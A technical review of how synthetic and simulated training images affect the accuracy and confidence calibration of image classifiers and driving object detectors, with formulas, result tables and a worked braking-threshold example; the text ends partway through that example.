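Other researchers train segmentation models to mark the pixels of unknown objects. Many of their training images contain objects pasted in from other photographs, and *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) warns that such unrealistic images encourage overfitting. In *ClimaOoD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead generated whole street scenes in six kinds of weather and light, with unusual objects at plausible sizes and positions. The gains on real test images were small. With the RbA method, for example, FPR95 fell from 3.97% to 3.52% on Fishyscapes' LostAndFound images, and average precision on RoadAnomaly rose from 78.3 to 81.3.

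They also found that the average FPR95 of existing methods rose from 7.8% in clear weather to 11.0% in adverse weather. But the test images were generated too, so the size of the increase in real fog or snow remains unknown.

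## How the share of synthetic images changes accuracy and calibration

Most developers who train on generated images also have some real photographs and must decide how many of each to use. In some experiments accuracy falls steadily as the synthetic fraction rises, and in others it improves. Much of this difference comes from whether the synthetic images replaced real ones or were added to them.

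### Replacing real images and adding synthetic ones

A developer with 1,000 real photographs can reach a synthetic fraction of 0.5 in two ways. She can replace 500 of them with generated images, which keeps the training set at 1,000 images, or she can add 1,000 generated images, which doubles the training set and keeps all the real data. Replacing images shows whether a generated image is as useful as a real one, while adding them shows whether generated images help a developer who already has the real ones.

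You, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?*, ran both experiments on CIFAR-10 with images from EDM, a diffusion model trained on the same dataset. Accuracy on the real test set gradually fell as they replaced more of the real images. Training on two or three times as many generated images as CIFAR-10 has real ones recovered a little of the loss, but real images alone always did better. When they kept every real image and added generated ones, accuracy generally rose, and it did not fall even with three generated images for each real one. That is a synthetic fraction of 0.75, which lowered accuracy when generated images replaced real ones.

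The same pattern appeared in semi-supervised training, where the network gets only a few labeled images (here four per class) and learns from the rest without labels. The error rate was 4.90% with real images, 5.94% when generated images replaced them and 4.68% when generated images supplemented them. The improvement from supplementing is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is much less certain than the loss from replacing. These error rates don't show how the network's confidence changed.

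### The confidence that a mixture teaches

Ordinary training pushes a classifier's confidence towards the share of similar training images that have the predicted label. When the training set mixes real and synthetic images, the two sources pull the confidence towards different values.

Let $f$ be the synthetic fraction. Let $r(x)$ be the density of real images at $x$, which is how common images like $x$ are among real photographs, and let $s(x)$ be the density of synthetic ones. The real images at $x$ belong to class A with probability $p_r(A \mid x)$, and the synthetic ones have that label with probability $p_s(A \mid x)$. Real images then supply $(1-f)\,r(x)$ of the training data at $x$, and synthetic images supply $f\,s(x)$. The share of all these images with label A is

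$$p_{\text{mix}}(A \mid x) = \frac{(1-f)\,r(x)\,p_r(A \mid x) + f\,s(x)\,p_s(A \mid x)}{(1-f)\,r(x) + f\,s(x)}$$

This is an average of the two probabilities, weighted by how much data each source supplies at that particular point.

Suppose that for an edge case, such as a truck photographed from an angle that makes it look like a bus, the real density is 0.10 and the real probability of "truck" is 0.60. The generator rarely produces such images, so the synthetic density is only 0.01, and their label is "truck" with probability 0.98 because generated classes overlap too little. At a synthetic fraction of 0.5, the real images have a weight of 0.05 and the synthetic ones 0.005, so the learned confidence is (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.005 × 0.98) / 0.055 = 0.63.

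| Synthetic fraction | Share of the training data at $x$ that is synthetic | Learned confidence | Excess over the correct 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 47% | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 91% | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.98 | 0.38 |

At this point, half the training set can be synthetic with almost no harm. Real images are ten times denser there than synthetic ones, so the synthetic images outweigh them only when the set has more than ten synthetic images for each real one. Beyond that ratio, confidence rises quickly, and the last 1% of real images makes a difference of 0.03.

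The edge case is a lenient one, because the generator mostly stays away from it. In the earlier example of two bell curves, the generator placed both classes correctly but gave them half the real spread. At $x = 0.5$, where a real image has a 0.73 chance of belonging to the likelier class, the generated images are about as dense as the real ones (0.246 against 0.241). Mixing the two sources there gives roughly the plain average of 0.73 and 0.98. Integrating the formula over all real images gives the calibration error for the whole test set:

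| Synthetic fraction | Accuracy on real images | ECE on real images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 0.059 |
| 0.9 | 84.1% | 0.105 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.117 |

Here the expected calibration error (ECE) grows almost in proportion to the synthetic fraction, so even a small fraction raises it. Accuracy stays the same because the boundary between the classes is in the same place for both sources. An experimenter who measured only accuracy might conclude that the synthetic images were harmless.

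The formula depends on the synthetic fraction but not on the number of images. With unlimited data and the same synthetic fraction, replacing real images with synthetic ones would therefore teach a model the same confidence as adding synthetic images to the real ones. The differences that You and colleagues measured arise because the number of real images was limited.

The formula is least reliable when data is limited, because it assumes that the training set has enough images near $x$ for the network to learn their label shares. In a set of 100,000 images with a synthetic fraction of 0.99, only 1,000 are real. If one real image in 1,000 shows a truck from that angle, the set contains one such photograph, and the network can't learn a share of 0.60 from its single label. The formula also assumes that the developer shuffles both sources together and weights every image equally, that the network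 doesn't memorize individual images, and that the real test images resemble the real training images.

The formula also assumes that the network responds in the same way to a real and a generated picture of the same thing, which is doubtful because networks can distinguish the two very easily. A ResNet-50 that You and colleagues trained to separate ImageNet photographs from the output of U-ViT-H/2, an advanced diffusion model, was right 99.95% of the time, and 99.78% of the time when given only the central 16 × 16 pixels. If a classifier separates the sources internally, hardly any synthetic images lie near a real photograph in the space it uses, and even a few real images can determine its confidence there. Training favors this separation wherever the class probabilities differ between the sources. How much ordinary classifiers separate the sources is unknown, but doing so would make a mixture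 better calibrated than the table of fractions suggests.

### Measured calibration of mixtures

Singh and colleagues measured the ECE of CLIP models trained on real images, synthetic images or both, at four training set sizes. The models came from Fan and colleagues, who used Stable Diffusion to generate the synthetic images from the captions in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. All figures are for classifying ImageNet photographs.

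| Training images | Measure | 64M | 128M | 256M | 371M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| | ECE | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Synthetic | Accuracy | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| | ECE | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Mixed | Accuracy | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| | ECE | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The model trained on the mixture had the lowest ECE at every size and about the same accuracy as the model trained on real images. It was also about as robust to corruption as the real-trained model at both 64 million and 371 million images. At 64 million, it kept 46% of its accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions, compared with 44% for the real-trained model and 29% for the synthetic-trained one. In flagging unknown scenes from the SUN collection, the model trained on the largest mixture had a false-positive rate of 78%, compared with 82% for real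 and 75% for synthetic training.

The formula can't explain why a mixture would be better calibrated than either source. An average of the real and synthetic probabilities always lies between them, so if the real-trained model were at its ideal, adding synthetic images could only make its confidence worse. But an ECE between 0.14 and 0.22 is far from ideal. CLIP isn't trained to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so its confidence in a class is a by-product of training and isn't automatically correct when the training data is real.

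Part of the advantage may come from the number of different images. Singh and colleagues describe the mixture as a random selection of real and synthetic images with a fixed total, but Fan and colleagues, who trained the models, say they fixed the number of captions. Each time a caption came up, they drew either its real image or its synthetic one at random. Each model went through the captions 32 times, so the mixed model probably saw both images for nearly every caption. If so, the synthetic images were added to the real ones instead of replacing some of them, and the mixed model saw up to twice as many different images as the real-only model, each about half as often. Guo and colleagues traced overconfidence to networks that have learned their training images too well, and fewer repeats should reduce this.

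At two sizes, the mixture can be compared with about the same number of real images. The mixture with 64 million captions had up to 128 million images and an ECE of 0.16, compared with 0.19 for the model trained on 128 million real images. The mixture with 128 million captions had an ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.16 for 256 million real images. Matching the number of images halves the mixture's advantage in ECE, from 0.06 to 0.03, and puts the mixture slightly behind in accuracy. The larger number of images therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the mixture's lower ECE.

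Errors in opposite directions could also cancel. If the correct confidence on a photograph is 0.8, and training on real images alone would give 0.9 and on synthetic images alone 0.7, a mixture would come out about right. This requires one kind of training to cause overconfidence and the other underconfidence on the same images, and the benchmark doesn't include the direction of the errors. If all the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence is accuracy plus ECE. At 371 million this was 0.80 for real training and 0.77 for the mixture, so the mixture would have been less confident without being less accurate. That fits the explanation of fewer repeats better than that of canceling errors.

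The experiment has only one kind of mixture at each size, so it doesn't show how ECE changes with the synthetic fraction. It also covers only image-text training on web captions, which vary far more than prompts made from class names. A supervised classifier trained on photographs and prototypical generated images might do much worse.

### Accuracy when synthetic images replace real ones

Researchers have varied the synthetic share in finer steps when measuring accuracy. The most systematic sweep is in *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data* (Wachter, Niehaus and Schöning, 2025). They kept the total number of training images fixed and used eleven mixtures, from wholly real to wholly synthetic in steps of 10%. They tested three datasets and three kinds of network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer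 (ViT), with ten repeats of everything and 1,800 networks in total. The synthetic images were Stable Diffusion imitations of CIFAR-10, computer-drawn LEGO bricks and, for DomainNet, black-and-white hand sketches in place of photographs. The table shows accuracy on real test images after all-real and all-synthetic training.

| Network | CIFAR-10: real / synthetic | LEGO: real / synthetic | DomainNet: real / synthetic |
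|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 50.9% / 13.3% | 67.0% / 14.2% | 20.6% / 2.4% |
| CNN | 64.1% / 14.3% | 55.8% / 1.3% | 28.7% / 3.5% |
| ViT | 51.7% / 12.6% | 63.0% / 1.3% | 26.6% / 3.5% |

Accuracy rose with every increase in the real share. The first 10% of real images improved it most, and each further increase helped less. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that a small set of real images can be a cheap remedy.

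The gaps in the table are probably larger than a practitioner would see. Wachter and colleagues used very plain networks, without augmentation or tuning, to isolate the effect of the mixture. Their best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 64.1%, whereas the semi-supervised networks of You and colleagues exceeded 95% on the same test set with only four labels per class.

Wachter and colleagues also compared two ways of using the same mixture: shuffling the synthetic and real images together, or training on the synthetic images until accuracy on real validation images stopped improving, then continuing on the real ones. Training in sequence was more accurate in 69 of the 81 settings, and roughly twice as accurate for the ViT on CIFAR-10 with 90% synthetic images. It was less accurate for the CNN with sketches, perhaps because the early layers had adapted to hard black-and-white edges and couldn't recover.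 The formula for mixtures doesn't apply to training in sequence, because the last images the network learns from are all real. The network's confidence should then move towards the real probabilities, but it has few real images to learn them from. The study measured only accuracy, so this remains untested.

The curve is much milder for a laboratory task. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs*, trained a network to detect air bubbles in the tips of a robot's pipettes. They used 2,240 training images in every run and tested on 480 real photographs. The numbers of mistakes are calculated from the published accuracies.

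| Synthetic images | Real images | Accuracy | Mistakes on 480 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,240 | 99.6% | 2 |
| 560 | 1,680 | 99.6% | 2 |
| 1,120 | 1,120 | 99.4% | 3 |
| 1,680 | 560 | 99.2% | 4 |
| 2,240 | 0 | 85.0% | 72 |

Replacing a quarter of the real images did not reduce accuracy. The first four rows differ by two test images, too few to rank the mixtures. Only the wholly synthetic set was clearly worse.

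The images in this task were easy to imitate because a fixed camera photographed every tip against a black backdrop, and Liu and colleagues made the synthetic images by using an image editor to change only the liquid in real photographs. A classifier then discarded images that didn't match their intended label. Like any filter that keeps only confident matches, it may have removed the ambiguous bubbles from which a model learns intermediate confidence.

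Liu and colleagues didn't measure calibration, which they name as future work. A network that gave every answer with full confidence would have an ECE equal to its error rate, which is 0.008 in the fourth row and 0.15 in the last. If confidence stayed high, calibration therefore worsened sharply, along with accuracy, once no real images remained.

Sweeps with a fixed total also don't compare the mixed training set with its real images alone, which developers need to know. The network trained on 560 real and 1,680 synthetic images made four mistakes, but nobody knows how many it would have made with only the 560 real images. If it would also have made about four, the synthetic images did not improve its accuracy. The first 10% of real images in the larger sweep need the same comparison, since a small real set might do well by itself.

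### Accuracy when synthetic images are added

Bansal and Grover varied the numbers of real and generated images on 100 ImageNet classes. They combined 25%, 50% or 100% of the 130,000 real photographs with generated sets half, one or two times the size of the full real set, and trained three networks on each of six combinations. More images of either kind raised accuracy on the shifted test sets. They never removed real images to make room for generated ones, so this result agrees with the part of the CIFAR-10 experiment that added images and doesn't conflict with the replacement sweeps. They measured accuracy and effective robustness, but not calibration.

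How much added images help also depends on the generator. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's Imagen on ImageNet. Fan and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that adding generated images to real ones can raise accuracy. Bansal and Grover report that training only on images from the fine-tuned Imagen (a synthetic fraction of 1) gave 67% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 38.1% for images from their own Stable Diffusion model, which was fine-tuned on the same photographs. They attribute the difference to the quality of the two base generators.

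Images from a game engine gave weaker gains. In *The Effects of using created Synthetic images in Computer Vision training*, Smutny and Jones (2025) rendered cats, dogs and metal welds in Unreal Engine. They trained the large network VGG16 and a small MobileNet to tell cats from dogs and good welds from defective ones. In each experiment they held the number of either real or synthetic images constant and increased the other.

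Adding rendered images to real ones had no consistent effect on accuracy. The clearest gain was VGG16's on welds, from 82.1% with real images alone to 86.8%, but 86.8% is the highest point on the curve, so the gain may be overstated. Adding real images to rendered ones improved accuracy greatly, and most of the improvement came from the first 300 real images. On welds, MobileNet scored 40.2% when trained only on rendered images and 81.4% with real images added. Always answering "defective" would have scored about 70%, because seven in ten welds in the dataset were defective.

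Rendered images also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. Smutny and Jones interpret this as better generalization, though a smaller gap without higher test accuracy may only mean that the training images became harder to fit. Harder training images might still reduce overconfidence, and measuring average confidence on the test images would show whether they did.

### Why no ratio is best everywhere

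Adding synthetic images helps less as the amount of real data grows. Fan and colleagues tested their CLIP models on fifteen other classification datasets, and the table gives the average accuracy.

| Captions | Real | Synthetic | Mixed | Gain from mixing, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 9.9% | 7.9% | 16.5% | 6.6 |
| 4M | 31.4% | 21.0% | 36.9% | 5.5 |
| 16M | 49.8% | 33.9% | 51.9% | 2.1 |
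| 128M | 62.3% | 42.9% | 63.4% | 1.1 |
| 371M | 65.7% | 48.8% | 66.1% | 0.4 |

The averages combine gains on some kinds of images with losses on others. With 371 million captions, mixing real and synthetic images at a single ratio raised one model's accuracy on photographs of textures from 50.1% to 56.8% and lowered its accuracy on flowers from 67.0% to 61.6%.

The fraction in the formula is the synthetic images' share of the total weight in the training loss, which can differ from their share of the dataset. If 90% of the images are synthetic, counting each real image nine times in the loss gives an effective fraction of 0.5, as does drawing real and synthetic images equally often. Two developers with the same files can therefore train at very different effective fractions. Repeating a few real images many times carries a greater risk that the network memorizes them.

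Calibration on edge cases is harder to maintain because the tolerable share of synthetic images varies from image to image. Suppose the model's confidence on the ambiguous truck must stay within 0.05 of the correct 0.60, and the generator labels 98% of such trucks "truck". If it draws them one-tenth as often as they occur in reality, the synthetic share can reach 60%. If it draws them as often as they occur in reality, the limit is 13%. In a mixture, a generator that avoids edge cases can therefore do less damage than one that draws them often with labels that are too certain.

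She can't determine these densities from the training set. Her best option is to compare several synthetic fractions on real images kept out of training, measuring confidence as well as accuracy. If those images show only ordinary trucks, the comparison will favor a fraction that may be far too high for unusual trucks.

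## Confidence of object detectors trained on simulated and generated driving scenes

An object detector may draw thirty boxes on one street scene, each with its own confidence. Driving systems mostly rely on detectors, so the calibration of a classifier trained on generated images is only indirect evidence about how a car would behave. Researchers have measured the calibration of detectors trained on video game images and tested on real streets. For detectors trained on the output of diffusion and world models, the main published results are accuracy scores.

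### When a box counts as correct

A predicted box almost never matches the true one exactly, so testers measure how much the two overlap. They divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover together. This ratio, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't touch. A box usually counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU is at least 0.5. This threshold is fairly lenient. A box of the right size that is a third of its width too far to one side has an IoU of exactly 0.5, so a box around a car 1.8 meters wide can be 60 centimeters off and still count as correct.

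The detector's calibration depends on the intersection-over-union (IoU) threshold for counting a box as correct. If a tester raises it to 0.75, some boxes that counted as correct now count as wrong, while their confidence stays the same.

*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) adapted expected calibration error (ECE) to detectors. Detection ECE, or D-ECE, is the same sum taken over boxes instead of images, with precision, the share of boxes that are correct, in place of accuracy:

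$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{prec}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of boxes. The same paper has a version that also sorts boxes by their position and size, since a detector may be calibrated in the middle of the image but not at the edges. Using five bins each for confidence, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height gives 3,125 bins, which take a very large test set to fill.

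D-ECE doesn't account for how well a correct box fits the object. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) proposed a localization-aware version, LaECE, which compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. LaECE is also computed for each class and then averaged, so that a common class like cars doesn't dominate.

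Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes around what it takes to be cars.

| Boxes | Confidence | Precision | Average IoU of correct boxes | Gap in D-ECE | Gap in LaECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

D-ECE is 0.10 and LaECE is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22. In the lower row, the detector is underconfident by D-ECE, because half the boxes are correct, but overconfident by LaECE, because precision times IoU is only 0.30.

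The detector found 68 cars. If the images contain 100, it missed 32, but these misses affect neither measure because a car without a box has no confidence score. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) makes the related objection that a test counting only correct and false boxes leaves out everything the detector assigned to the background.

*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) proposes LaECE₀, a version of LaECE without the IoU threshold. In one of the paper's examples, a detector draws boxes around two cars, with IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. D-ECE is lowest when the confidences are 1 and 0, but the rest of the system would then treat the second car as absent. LaECE is lowest at 0.74 and 0. LaECE₀ is lowest at 0.74 and 0.48, so that confidence matches how well each box fits.

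They also reject the compromise in *Beyond Classification* (2023), which averages D-ECE over several IoU thresholds. A box with an IoU of 0.6 is correct at a threshold of 0.5 and wrong at 0.75. If its confidence is $p$, its errors at these thresholds are $1-p$ and $p$, which always average 0.5, so the average error is the same for every confidence.

### Training on a video game and testing on real streets

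The standard simulated training set is Sim10k, which contains 10,000 images from the game Grand Theft Auto V with a box around every car. *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2021) reported that a detector trained on Sim10k was poorly calibrated on Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs, and that a detector trained on Cityscapes was significantly better calibrated.

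In *Towards Improving Calibration in Object Detection Under Domain Shift*, Munir, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained two common detectors, FCOS and Faster R-CNN, on Sim10k and tested them on other Sim10k images and on Cityscapes. They also tried temperature scaling and a new training loss called TCD. The table gives D-ECE and average precision (AP) at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | D-ECE on Sim10k | AP on Sim10k | D-ECE on Cityscapes | AP on Cityscapes |
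|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 0.161 | 79.2 | 0.122 | 37.6 |
| FCOS, temperature scaling | 0.234 | 78.7 | 0.207 | 38.1 |
| FCOS, TCD | 0.149 | 83.4 | 0.096 | 42.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.237 | 66.2 | 0.139 | 33.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, temperature scaling | 0.150 | 66.3 | 0.119 | 34.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, TCD | 0.145 | 66.7 | 0.111 | 33.9 |

Both ordinary detectors lost about half their AP on real streets, yet their D-ECE was lower there than on the game images. This doesn't show that they became more trustworthy, because much of the lost AP may come from missed cars, which D-ECE doesn't count. The detectors may also have been underconfident on the game images, so the shift could have lowered their D-ECE by accident, an effect Hekler and colleagues found in classifiers. Signed errors would show whether this happened.

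The 2021 result is compatible with this one because it compares two detectors on the same real photographs, while the table compares one detector on two sets of images.

Simulation may not be the main source of the error. Munir and colleagues also trained FCOS on KITTI, which contains real road photographs taken from a different viewing angle. On Cityscapes, that detector had a D-ECE of 0.130 and an AP of 37.4, nearly the same as the detector trained on the game. Real photographs of other roads were evidently no better for calibration than 10,000 screenshots. The small difference in favor of the game means little, because they didn't report the variation between training runs.

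The predicted boxes also fitted the cars loosely. For FCOS trained on Sim10k, AP on Cityscapes fell from 37.6 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 to 14.9 at 0.75, so a confidence that matched precision at the first threshold would be far too high at the second. AP averaged over a range of thresholds was 36.6 for large cars and 3.8 for small ones. Cars that look small in an image are mostly distant, and a fast-moving car needs to detect them early. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure calibration by object size.

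### Losses that train for calibration

TCD adds two penalties to a detector's usual training. One penalizes the gap between each class's average confidence over a small batch of images and how often the class occurs. The other penalizes the gap between the confidence of each box on an object and the box's IoU. On Cityscapes, TCD lowered the D-ECE of both detectors, although the loss was computed only on game images. Leaving out the IoU penalty raised FCOS's D-ECE from 0.096 to 0.103 but also raised its AP from 42.4 to 44.9, so this penalty improved calibration but reduced accuracy.

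Munir and colleagues also tested detectors that train on labeled game images together with unlabeled photographs of real streets. EPM, which extends FCOS by pushing the network to represent both kinds of image alike, reached an AP of 46.7 on Cityscapes, 9 points above FCOS, but its D-ECE was 0.160, against 0.122 for FCOS. SSAL, which learns from pseudo-labels, reached an AP of 49.5 with a D-ECE of 0.136. The unlabeled real images therefore improved detection but worsened calibration. Adding TCD lowered the D-ECE to 0.099 for EPM and 0.085 for SSAL.

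*Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) proposes a loss that calibrates both class confidence and box position, and its tests include the shift from Sim10k to Cityscapes. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) proposes a loss that trains confidence to match whether a box's IoU exceeds a threshold. Like D-ECE, this loss does not account for how well a correct box fits.

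*Cal-DETR* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023) presents a calibration method for detection transformers, which refine their boxes in a series of layers. The method measures how much each class score varies from layer to layer and shrinks the scores that vary most. During training, it also mixes the scores of different objects and softens their labels to match. The researchers trained a Deformable DETR detector on simulated images from Sim10k and tested it on daylight photographs from BDD100K, a large set of real driving images.

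| Training | D-ECE on Sim10k | D-ECE on BDD100K | AP on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.103 | 0.073 | 46.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.157 | 0.105 | 46.6 |
| MDCA | 0.100 | 0.088 | 45.7 |
| MbLS | 0.225 | 0.168 | 47.4 |
| TCD | 0.086 | 0.066 | 46.0 |
| Cal-DETR | 0.062 | 0.063 | 46.5 |

Cal-DETR lowered detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) by 0.041 on the game images but by only 0.010 on the real ones, so most of the improvement in simulation didn't carry over. On the real images, its D-ECE was 0.003 lower than TCD's.

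### Kuzucu and colleagues' objections

Temperature scaling appears harmful in these comparisons, which is suspicious. For FCOS and Deformable DETR, it worsened D-ECE even on Sim10k test images, although the Cal-DETR experiment had also fitted the temperature on Sim10k images. A temperature of 1 leaves the confidences unchanged, so fitting this single parameter should rarely worsen calibration on images from the same dataset, unless the fit used a different set of boxes or a different objective from the test.

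Kuzucu and colleagues found such faults throughout the usual tests. Researchers commonly compute D-ECE only on boxes with a confidence of at least 0.30, but AP on the 100 most confident boxes in each image. A practitioner would choose one threshold and use one set of boxes. The choice of threshold can also change which detector appears better calibrated. On COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, Cal-DETR was better calibrated than a temperature-scaled Deformable DETR at 0.30 but clearly worse at every other threshold they plotted.

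They also found that earlier studies had fitted the simple corrections on photographs from another dataset. The next table shows how much this affects isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve that maps confidence to observed correctness.

| Deformable DETR on COCO | D-ECE |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.128 |
| Cal-DETR | 0.087 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on Objects365, another photo collection | 0.142 |
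| Isotonic regression fitted on COCO | 0.013 |

Earlier studies also used weak baseline detectors. They had trained Deformable DETR on Cityscapes, which has 3,000 images, for only 50 epochs, a schedule made for COCO's 118,000 images. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained Deformable DETR four times as long on larger images, its D-ECE fell from 0.138 to 0.029 and its overall AP rose from 26.8 to 36.1. It was then more accurate and better calibrated than Cal-DETR trained the same way. Some of the benefit that papers credited to special losses may therefore have come from comparing them with undertrained detectors.

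This casts doubt on the Sim10k results too, but doesn't overturn them, because Kuzucu and colleagues trained only on real photographs. Their result is also of limited use to a developer whose images are all simulated, because isotonic regression made calibration worse when it was fitted on real photographs from the wrong collection. It still reduced LaECE₀ in simulated fog when it was fitted on clear Cityscapes images (from 0.185 to 0.100), but it slightly raised LaECE₀ on a set with larger natural differences when it was fitted on COCO (from 0.164 to 0.172).

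*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which studies the detection of people in infrared drone images, accepts that simple corrections beat Cal-DETR and concludes that a special loss is worthwhile only if it fixes something that rescaling can't. It proposes the definition of a correct box as one such problem, because IoU is unreliable for tiny objects. If a box 100 pixels wide and high is off by 3 pixels in both directions, its IoU is 0.89. The same error gives a 10-pixel box an IoU of 0.32, and the detection counts as false. The paper considers IoU stable for cameras on vehicles, although a pedestrian far down the road can also be only a few pixels wide.

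### Detectors trained on generated video

*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* tested whether video from a driving world model improves 3D object detection. The researchers used the road maps and 3D boxes of real recordings to generate new video of the same layouts in seven conditions, such as fog, snow and night. A vision-language model checked each clip for visible faults, such as an object that disappears, and discarded 3% of the clips. The remaining clips kept the original boxes as labels.

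The detectors were tested on real clips from Waymo Open, a public driving dataset, and RDS-HQ, a set of NVIDIA recordings. They were scored from 0 to 100 on LET-AP, a form of average precision (AP) for camera-based 3D detection that tolerates some error in an object's distance.

| Real training data | Test clips | Real only | One-third synthetic | Half synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | All | 62.5 | 63.4 | 62.7 |
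| Waymo | Night | 58.0 | 59.9 | 59.8 |
| RDS-HQ, 2,000 clips | All | 29.9 | 33.2 | 33.7 |
| RDS-HQ, 2,000 clips | Fog | 26.5 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| RDS-HQ, 20,000 clips | All | 45.9 | 47.7 | 48.9 |
| RDS-HQ, 20,000 clips | Fog | 41.8 | 43.5 | 44.2 |
| RDS-HQ, 2,000 clips, six cameras | All | 33.3 | 34.5 | 33.5 |

Adding generated clips to the real ones helped most where real data was scarce. On Waymo, the gain was at most about one point overall. When half the clips were synthetic, a stricter score that penalizes errors in distance fell from 44.6 with real clips alone to 43.9. The gains were larger on RDS-HQ, perhaps partly because the generator had been trained on 750 hours of RDS-HQ recordings. In another experiment on NVIDIA's recordings, the researchers generated video from road maps that didn't belong to the real training clips. Adding this video to 1,000 real clips raised LET-AP by 14.5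 points, about as much as using 9.3 times as many real clips would have.

In the paper's lane-detection test, generated video raised the F1 score in fog from 0.524 to 0.573. As a control, ordinary image filters that imitate rain, fog and darkness raised it to about 0.55, which suggests that roughly half of the gain did not need a generator.

The detection results include three versions of AP but no D-ECE, so the detectors' confidence is almost untested. Like AUROC, AP depends only on how the boxes rank by confidence.

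More varied training images may make a detector's confidence less well calibrated. *Improving Single Domain-Generalized Object Detection* (2024) diversified a detector's training images to help it cope with unfamiliar scenes. This improved detection but worsened D-ECE on both familiar and unfamiliar images. A further training step that aligned the detector's behavior across the varied images corrected the problem on unfamiliar ones. Generated weather also diversifies training images, so it could likewise improve detection while worsening calibration. Anyone with the trained detectors and the real test clips could check this without further training.

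### Detectors trained on text-to-image pictures

*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* always mixed generated clips with real ones. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* includes a harsher test, with no real images in the detector's training set, although it uses ImageNet's object classes rather than street scenes. Text-to-image models don't output object locations, so the researchers used SAM3, a segmentation model, to draw the bounding boxes. They labeled the real ImageNet photographs the same way to keep the comparison fair, then trained a Faster R-CNN on each set. The detector's backbone, which extracts features from the image, was pretrained on real ImageNet photographs, so even the detectors trained on generated images had learned partly from real ones.

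| Training images | AP on real images | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.75 | AP on the generator's own images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 20.2 | 47.6 | 14.1 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 11.9 | 32.1 | 6.2 | 25.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 11.0 | 28.7 | 6.4 | 47.7 |
| Flux-dev | 6.5 | 17.2 | 3.2 | 50.1 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 6.1 | 17.3 | 3.2 | 41.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 3.1 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 69.5 |

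Here too, detectors trained on images from newer generators did worse. The one trained on Qwen-Image's pictures scored 69.5 on new Qwen-Image pictures and 3.1 on photographs. Detectors trained on generated images also placed boxes less accurately. Raising the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 left the photograph-trained detector with 30% of its AP and the others with 19% to 22%.

SAM3 also labeled the test photographs, and its mistakes count against every detector, so the absolute numbers should be treated with caution. The ranking is more reliable because all the detectors were tested on the same photographs and boxes.

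The detection test reports only AP, and a score of 3.1 could mean that the detector drew many confident boxes in the wrong places or that it drew hardly any boxes. A braking system would have to deal with phantom objects in the first case and missed objects in the second. D-ECE would reveal the confident false boxes, but it could look excellent for a detector that drew only three boxes, all correct, in a thousand photographs.

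### What miscalibrated boxes do to a braking threshold

Suppose a car brakes hard when a box in its lane has a confidence above some threshold. A needless stop has a loss of 1, and driving into a real obstacle has a loss of 4. (A real safety analysis would weigh a collision far more heavily, which lowers the threshold but doesn't change the argument.) If a box is correct with probability $p$, braking has an expected loss of $1-p$ and driving on has an expected loss of $4p$. Braking is better when $p$ exceeds 0.2, so a designer who trusts the detector's confidence sets the threshold at 0.2.

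The detector then draws boxes on two different roads, one around a shadow that it labels "pedestrian" and one around an overturned truck in fog that it labels correctly.

| Box | Confidence | Share of such boxes that are correct | Cost of braking | Cost of driving on | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Brakes |
| Overturned truck | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 2.8 | Drives on |

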